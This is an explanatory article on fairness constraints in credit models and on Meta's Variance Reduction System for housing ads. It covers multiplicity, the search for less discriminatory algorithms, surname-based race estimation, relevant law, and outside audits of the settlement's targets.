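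The approval ratio also has sampling error. If 44% of 500 Black applicants pass under Model B, chance typically moves that rate by about 2.2 points and the ratio by about 0.04. So if the measured ratio is 0.88, the true ratio could be above or below 0.90.

### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

Accuracy depends on the number of mistakes, not on who bears them. Suppose 200 Black and 800 white people apply for loans, and two models agree about all but 40 of them, 20 from each group. Half of each 20 would repay. The first model approves the 20 white applicants and refuses the 20 Black applicants, and the second does the opposite. Each makes 20 mistakes about these 40 people, so the two models are equally accurate.

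| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 80 of 200 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White applicants approved | 420 of 800 (52.5%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Approval ratio | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Researchers use the term "multiplicity" for the existence of many equally accurate models. It arises because training involves arbitrary choices, such as which records to hold out and what order to process the rest in. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that when a model has a disparate impact, multiplicity almost always makes a less discriminatory alternative available.

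*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows when accuracy rules out equal selection rates. Take two groups of 500 people with repayment rates of 90% and 80%. A perfect classifier would select 50 more people from the first group. The least damaging way to equalise the selection rates is to refuse 50 of the 850 people who would repay, which lowers the true positive rate to 94% and leaves the false positive rate at zero, a difference of 0.94. If the true and false positive rates count equally, any classifier with a difference of 0.94 or less therefore has an equally good counterpart that selects both groups at the same rate. Real credit models are far less accurate. One of Black and colleagues' interviewees described a baseline model that scored 0.5 on a standard measure of the same difference.

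This proves only that a suitable set of decisions exists. Finding it could require knowing in advance who will repay, and Laufer and colleagues caution that less discriminatory models are not always available or easy to find. They also prove that finding the least discriminatory classifier is computationally hard in general, even with complete information about the population, but that an efficient algorithm can find one very close to it.

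### Gaps that return with new applicants

A lender that tries many models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap is partly selecting for luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and independent sampling errors typically move each measurement by 2 points. The smallest measured gap will then be about 5 points, but the gap among new applicants will still be 10. The lender can detect this by measuring the chosen model again on people whose data it didn't use to choose the model.

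In practice, a search can still reduce disparities. Laufer and colleagues retrained a classifier up to 100 times on resampled income data and picked the model with the smallest gap between groups on a separate set. On average, the gap also shrank on new data, with no loss of accuracy. But the more models they trained, the less likely they were to pick the one with the smallest gap on new data.

The same problem affects lawsuits. Someone suing a lender can examine applicants who arrived after the lender chose its model, and pick an alternative that happens to treat those people more equally. With no limit on the alternative's complexity, they could always construct one. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to judge an alternative by how it could reasonably be expected to perform in future. Courts would use only the data the lender had at the time to decide whether it was at fault, but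 would also consider the newer data when deciding which model it should use from now on.

Critics also object that a search could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, give a rule for stopping. After t models, with 95% confidence, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most:

1 − (20(t − 1) + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

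After 61 models, this is about 11%. If the best gap so far is 5 points, the next model can narrow it by at most 5 points, so the expected gain is below 0.6 points. The lender stops when the expected gain no longer justifies the cost of training another model. In tests on income, employment and mortgage data, the actual gains fell to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10.

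The guarantee covers only repeated runs of one training procedure. Different inputs, better data or another type of model might still reduce the gap. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending to illustrate a search both within one model type and across several.

### Race estimated from a surname and an address

Outside mortgage lending, US lenders usually have no record of an applicant's race. Many estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and updates it using the applicant's address:

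P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black rather than white are then 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance of being Black. Relman Colfax counted such a person as 67% of a Black applicant and 33% of a white one. Other analysts assign people to a group only if the probability is above a cut-off such as 80%, which excludes anyone who doesn't reach the cut-off for any group.

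The fractional method can greatly underestimate a gap in approval rates. Suppose 1,000 applicants in one neighbourhood each have an 80% chance of being Black, and 1,000 in another each have a 20% chance. These probabilities are correct, everyone else is white, and the lender approves 40% of Black and 60% of white applicants in both places. The overall approval rates are 44% in the first neighbourhood and 56% in the second. Weighting people by their probabilities gives estimated approval rates of 46.4% for Black applicants and 53.6% for white applicants. The estimated gap is about 7 points, while the true gap is 20, so a constraint that allows an estimated gap of up to 10 points would leave the model unchanged.

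A strict constraint could close the estimated gap by moving approvals between neighbourhoods:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved, mostly Black neighbourhood | 40% | 46% |
| White applicants approved, mostly Black neighbourhood | 60% | 66% |
| Black applicants approved, mostly white neighbourhood | 40% | 34% |
| White applicants approved, mostly white neighbourhood | 60% | 54% |
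| Estimated gap | 7 points | 0 |
| True gap | 20 points | 13 points |

The constraint helps Black applicants overall, but a large gap remains that the lender can no longer see, and Black applicants in the mostly white neighbourhood are worse off than before. Using a cut-off can instead make the estimated gap larger than the true one, because it counts as Black mainly people from segregated areas, where incomes may be lower. Native American and multiracial applicants get no protection, because Relman Colfax found the estimates for them too unreliable to test their results.

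### The law in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from this kind of enforcement, but the underlying statutes remain, and borrowers can still sue. An April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate-impact liability from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Black and colleagues point out that this change does not settle what the act itself prohibits, and that courts have consistently read the act to cover disparate impact.

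Title VII itself still provides for disparate-impact claims in employment, whatever happens to the four-fifths guidelines. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also allows them, and an agency cannot overrule that decision.

None of these laws sets a value for τ. Hays and colleagues note that the federal housing department wrote in 2020 that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs". In 2023, they note, it wrote that some extra cost does not disqualify an alternative.

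States can act on their own. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender over its use of AI and other consumer protection violations, according to NCLC's *Appendix B Examples of Discrimination* (2025).

The European Union's AI Act addresses the missing data. It classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. A lender could then measure the gap without guessing ethnicity from surnames, but the article does not oblige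 applicants to reveal it.

### Whether to require a search

The argument for requiring lenders to search is that they can do it cheaply and no one else can do it well. Training 60 models costs little in many settings, and applicants do not have the training data. Lenders also seem unlikely to search voluntarily. One of Black and colleagues' interviewees said of lenders, "They do it because they're afraid of regulation." Interviewees feared examinations by regulators more than lawsuits, so the federal retreat may weaken lenders' search programmes even where borrowers can still sue.

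Opponents doubt that searches achieve much, and object that no one has told lenders how far to search. The stopping rule partly addresses the second objection, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. In Relman Colfax's experience, alternatives commonly lose some accuracy.

Another objection is that a gap in approvals may be the wrong target. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) tests an online lender's loans for bias by comparing their profitability. If a lender charges one group too much for its risk, loans to that group should be unusually profitable. Loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other groups, which suggests the lender's algorithm favoured Black borrowers. This result concerns prices for people who got loans, while Upstart's gap was in approvals, so the two findings are compatible. But a lender that passes one test can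 fail the other, so a duty to search for a less discriminatory model has to specify which gap to reduce.

A search for a less discriminatory model also covers only the people who apply. Relman Colfax warns that marketing can screen out disadvantaged people before they reach the credit model. The approval ratio may then look good because the people the model would have refused never saw an offer.

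## Meta's housing ads: a fairness target written by a legal settlement

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram choose who is eligible to see an ad, and software run by Meta, which owns both platforms, decides which of those people see it. In 2022 the US Justice Department alleged that this software discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics when it delivered housing ads, so some people might never hear of a home they could have rented or bought. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to a settlement that limited how far the audience for a housing ad could differ from the people eligible to see it.

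To meet those limits, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which repeatedly measures who has seen each ad while it is running and changes the ad's chances in later auctions. This differs from training a classifier once under a constraint, but the settlement still had to specify a rate, the groups to compare and a tolerance, as a fairness constraint does. The case therefore shows what can happen to people while a company meets such a target in live use.

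### The settlement

The US housing department filed a complaint about Meta's housing ads in 2018. The following year, in a separate settlement with civil rights groups, Meta agreed to limit targeting, and it no longer lets housing advertisers choose people by age, sex or postcode. Researchers then found that the ad delivery software could still favour some groups when advertisers chose a very broad audience.

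The reason lies in how Meta fills each ad slot. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains that eligible ads compete in an auction, which the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. If women click on a certain kind of ad less often than men, the software will tend to show it to men, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

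The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to develop a system that reduces such differences by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. For housing ads, Meta also had to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. The two sides agreed on numerical targets in January 2023. Without that agreement, the settlement would have become void and the government could have pursued its lawsuit.

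### Eligible ratio, delivery ratio and variance

An impression is one display of an ad to one person. The delivery ratio is the share of an ad's impressions that go to a particular group. The eligible ratio is the share that the group would receive if delivery matched the eligible audience. Variance measures the distance between the two:

variance = ½ Σ | eligible ratio(g) − delivery ratio(g) |

The sum runs over all groups g. Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%, so moving 10% of all impressions from women to men would close the gap. For race, the calculation uses four categories: Black, Hispanic, white and other. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, as Upstart's monitor did.

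Under the settlement, the eligible ratio weights each eligible person by the number of ads of any kind that Meta showed them in the previous 30 days. If an audience consists of 100 men who each saw 300 ads and 100 women who each saw 200, the eligible ratio is 60% men and 40% women. Meta says it uses recent impressions because it can't know in advance which eligible people will log in while an ad is running.

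The baseline also depends on the advertiser's choices. A landlord who advertises only in a mostly white area can reach a mostly white audience and still have zero variance. Meta considers the baseline reasonable because housing advertisers can no longer target by protected attributes and must include everyone within at least 15 miles of a chosen location.

In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Timmaraju, Zeng and other engineers of the system relate the target to two familiar definitions of fairness. Low variance resembles equal opportunity if targeting decides who is qualified to see an ad, and demographic parity if targeting is only a rough guess at who might be interested.

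### How many ads had to comply

The settlement set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within a limit, so not every ad had to have a low variance. The targets rose in three stages during 2023 under a joint letter to the court, filed by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). The table gives the first and last stages.

| Variance limit | Ads with over 1,000 impressions, April 2023 | Ads with over 1,000 impressions, December 2023 | Ads with at least 300 impressions, December 2023 |
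|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 56.8% |

Under the final targets, 19% of the larger ads could have a racial variance above 10%, and the letter set no upper limit on that variance. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions did not count.

### How the system changes bids

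The system works in rounds:

1. It lets a new housing ad run without adjustment for a fixed number of impressions, which Meta has not published.
2. It counts the impressions by group, adds random noise to protect privacy, and works out which groups have received too few.
3. Each time the ad enters an auction, a controller receives this information and a numerical summary of the person's past activity. It predicts whether showing them the ad would reduce the variance.
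4. It multiplies the advertiser's part of the total value by a number above 1 to make the ad more likely to win, or below 1 to make it less likely.
5. After another batch of impressions, it measures again.

Suppose an ad's total value is 5, of which 4 comes from the bid and 1 from quality. If the strongest rival has a value of 6, the ad loses. Multiplying the bid portion by 1.5 raises the ad's total to 7, so it wins. If the strongest rival were instead worth 4.5, the ad would win without a multiplier, but a multiplier of 0.5 would lower its total to 3 and it would lose.

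The controller has no access to anyone's sex or estimated race. Like the hiring classifiers with a hidden attribute, it has to rely on how closely a person resembles members of a group. When women have received too few impressions, a man whose online activity is typical of women may also see the ad more often.

Meta trained separate controllers for sex and race. The system raises an ad's bid only if both controllers select an increase. Otherwise, a simpler version of the system leaves the bid unchanged, while a more effective version lowers it. In the more effective version, a disagreement between the controllers therefore also seems to make the ad less likely to appear.

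In a two-week test on Meta's platforms, the version that could only raise bids reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for race. The version that could also lower bids reduced it by 76% for sex and 54% for race. These results support Meta's claim that the system makes audiences more representative, but they do not measure how many people saw the ads or what the ads cost.

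### What the target leaves out

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California, examined the settlement and the system from outside Meta. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, they found three ways Meta could meet the target without giving more people access to housing ads.

The target counts impressions instead of people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex receives half the impressions. With an eligible ratio of 50%, the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen the ad. The controller's training has the same weakness, because a repeat impression earns the same reward as reaching someone new. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

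Coverage also counts every ad equally, so an ad with 1,000 impressions matters as much as one with a million. Meta could in principle leave its largest ads uncorrected and still comply. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers took about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 19% received 78.9% of the impressions, while a random 19% would receive about 19%.

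This calculation shows what the rules permit. It is not evidence that Meta exempted large advertisers, and it assumes that housing ads vary in size much as political ads do. The coverage targets were slightly higher for ads with over 1,000 impressions, which suggests that the two sides expected the system to work better on larger ads. The independent reviewer could have checked whether it did, since Meta gave the reviewer the number of impressions for each ad. Imana and colleagues recommend separate coverage targets for ads of different sizes.

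Finally, Meta could meet the target by levelling down, for example by showing an ad less often to men instead of more often to women. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), which explains the audit to general readers, makes the same criticism. A rule that total impressions must not fall would prevent this, but the extra impressions could still go to people who had already seen the ad.

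### Thirty-six pairs of ads

To test the system in practice, Imana and colleagues bought ads in pairs. The two ads in each pair had the same content and budget, but the researchers declared only one of them to be a housing ad, which should switch the system on. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead.

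Each ad ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20. The researchers uploaded lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta reports the region of the people who see an ad but not their race, so the lists included only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others. The researchers could then infer race from region. Six ads, two attributes and three separate audiences made 36 pairs.

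| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Race tests with a variance below 10% | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Mean number of people reached | – | 9.82% lower |
| Mean cost per person reached | – | 12.02% higher |

The system brought the variance below 5% in 15 of the 18 race tests. In the tests by sex, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases, so the system had less to correct. These results were the first independent evidence from live ads that the system does what the settlement required.

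The changes in reach and cost are largely the same finding, because reaching 9.8% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. An advertiser spending $20 reached a more representative but smaller audience.

The researchers looked more closely at the hair-product ad, which they expected Meta to show mainly to Black women. In the corrected version of their paper, both groups lost exposure in four of the six comparisons (all three by sex and one of the three by race). In a fifth, one group lost much more than the other gained. The system also reduced the number of Black people who saw this ad. A shortfall and a surplus count equally toward variance, so the target protects a disadvantaged group only when the software would otherwise have shown it too few ads.

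Meta says in its white paper that the adjustments do not necessarily change what an advertiser pays, since the price also depends on competing ads, quality and other factors. Higher average costs are consistent with this, because an advertiser may well pay more when a boost lifts its ad above a stronger rival than when the ad could have won without the boost.

### Weaker results for jobs and credit

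The settlement covered only housing. Austin (2023), Meta's vice president for civil rights, announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the company had voluntarily extended the system to US employment and credit ads and would soon apply it to housing and employment ads in Canada.

Imana and colleagues reran the hair-product ad on three audiences, declaring it as a job or credit ad. They estimated the eligible ratio for Black users at 42%.

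| How the researchers declared the ad | Share of impressions going to Black users |
|---|---|
| Not in a special category | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance stayed above 10% for both employment and credit. This was a small test of one ad, so it can't show how the system performs on job and credit ads in general. But it suggests that Meta applied a looser standard where no settlement set one. Imana and colleagues want Meta to publish its targets for these ads.

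### How far the experiments can be trusted

The researchers had no access to Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with the system on. This tends to make those ads look close to the target. But among the people on their lists whom Meta had matched to accounts, Black users made up about 43% and men 45%, almost the same as the estimates of 42% and 45%, so the estimation method probably doesn't explain the large fall in racial variance.

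The measured cost is less certain. To stop the paired ads from competing with each other, the researchers showed them to different people, so one ad could have faced stronger competition than the other. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces this problem but does not remove it. A one-day campaign also gives the system little time to correct an early imbalance, and the correction might cost less over several weeks.

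Declaring that an ad is for housing may also change the delivery models' inputs, as well as the bids. Meta's white paper describes removing inputs linked to protected characteristics from the models that deliver housing, employment and credit ads. If this makes the models worse at predicting who will respond, some of the lost reach could come from the missing inputs and not from the Variance Reduction System. The paired tests measure the combined effect of the two.

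### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues then tested a simpler way of reaching a balanced audience. They split the $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system, again in 36 tests.

In the vast majority of tests, splitting the budget reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person. This may be because each small campaign's budget can go to the cheapest impressions within its group, while Meta's system applies a fixed boost to win particular auctions. The researchers conclude that Meta's design causes the loss of reach, and that an audience can be balanced without that loss.

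Equal budgets do not guarantee equal exposure. If 1,000 impressions cost $5 among men and $4 among women, spending $10 on each group buys 2,000 impressions for men and 2,500 for women. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance would be about 6%, which is within the 10% limit but over the 5% limit. The number of campaigns also grows quickly as the advertiser adds attributes.

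A landlord could not use this method on Meta's platforms, because Meta bars housing advertisers from targeting by protected attributes. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget for the advertiser, using the data on sex and estimated race that it already uses to measure variance. Openly using group membership to decide who sees an ad would be easier to explain than adjustments based on resemblance, but it could face the same kind of legal objection as separate thresholds in hiring. The researchers present the method as evidence that better designs exist, not as a finished replacement.

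### Meta's account and the reviewer's checks

Meta accepts in its white paper that people's behaviour online may reflect past injustice, so a model that predicts clicks accurately can still reproduce unequal access even after biased inputs are removed. It presents the system as a response to this problem. The system therefore corrects differences in ad delivery whatever their cause, including chance and competition from other advertisers.

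Meta also points to outside verification by the consultancy Guidehouse, which checked every four months whether the company had met the coverage targets. Austin reported that Guidehouse had confirmed compliance in the first two reports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* lists five reports up to December 2024.

Meta proposed the reviewer, Guidehouse, subject to the government's consent, and paid for its work. For these checks, Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage from totals that Meta supplied. It ran no test ads and received no information about costs. It could confirm that Meta had met the target as written, but it would not have detected the fall in reach that Imana and colleagues measured.

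### After the settlement

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, and neither side appears to have announced an extension. If it did end then, Meta no longer has to run the Variance Reduction System, meet the coverage targets or pay for a reviewer, but it must still comply with the Fair Housing Act.

Meta does not seem to have said whether the system is still running, but it has kept at least some of the surrounding rules. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded a Meta help page in August 2026 that still treated ads for housing, employment and financial products as special categories. According to Meta's *2025 Out-of-cycle changes*, the financial category replaced the one for credit in January 2025, and advertisers who use it must accept limits on their choice of audience. Meta was already restricting advertisers' choices in 2019, when researchers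 found that its own software could still skew who saw the ads.
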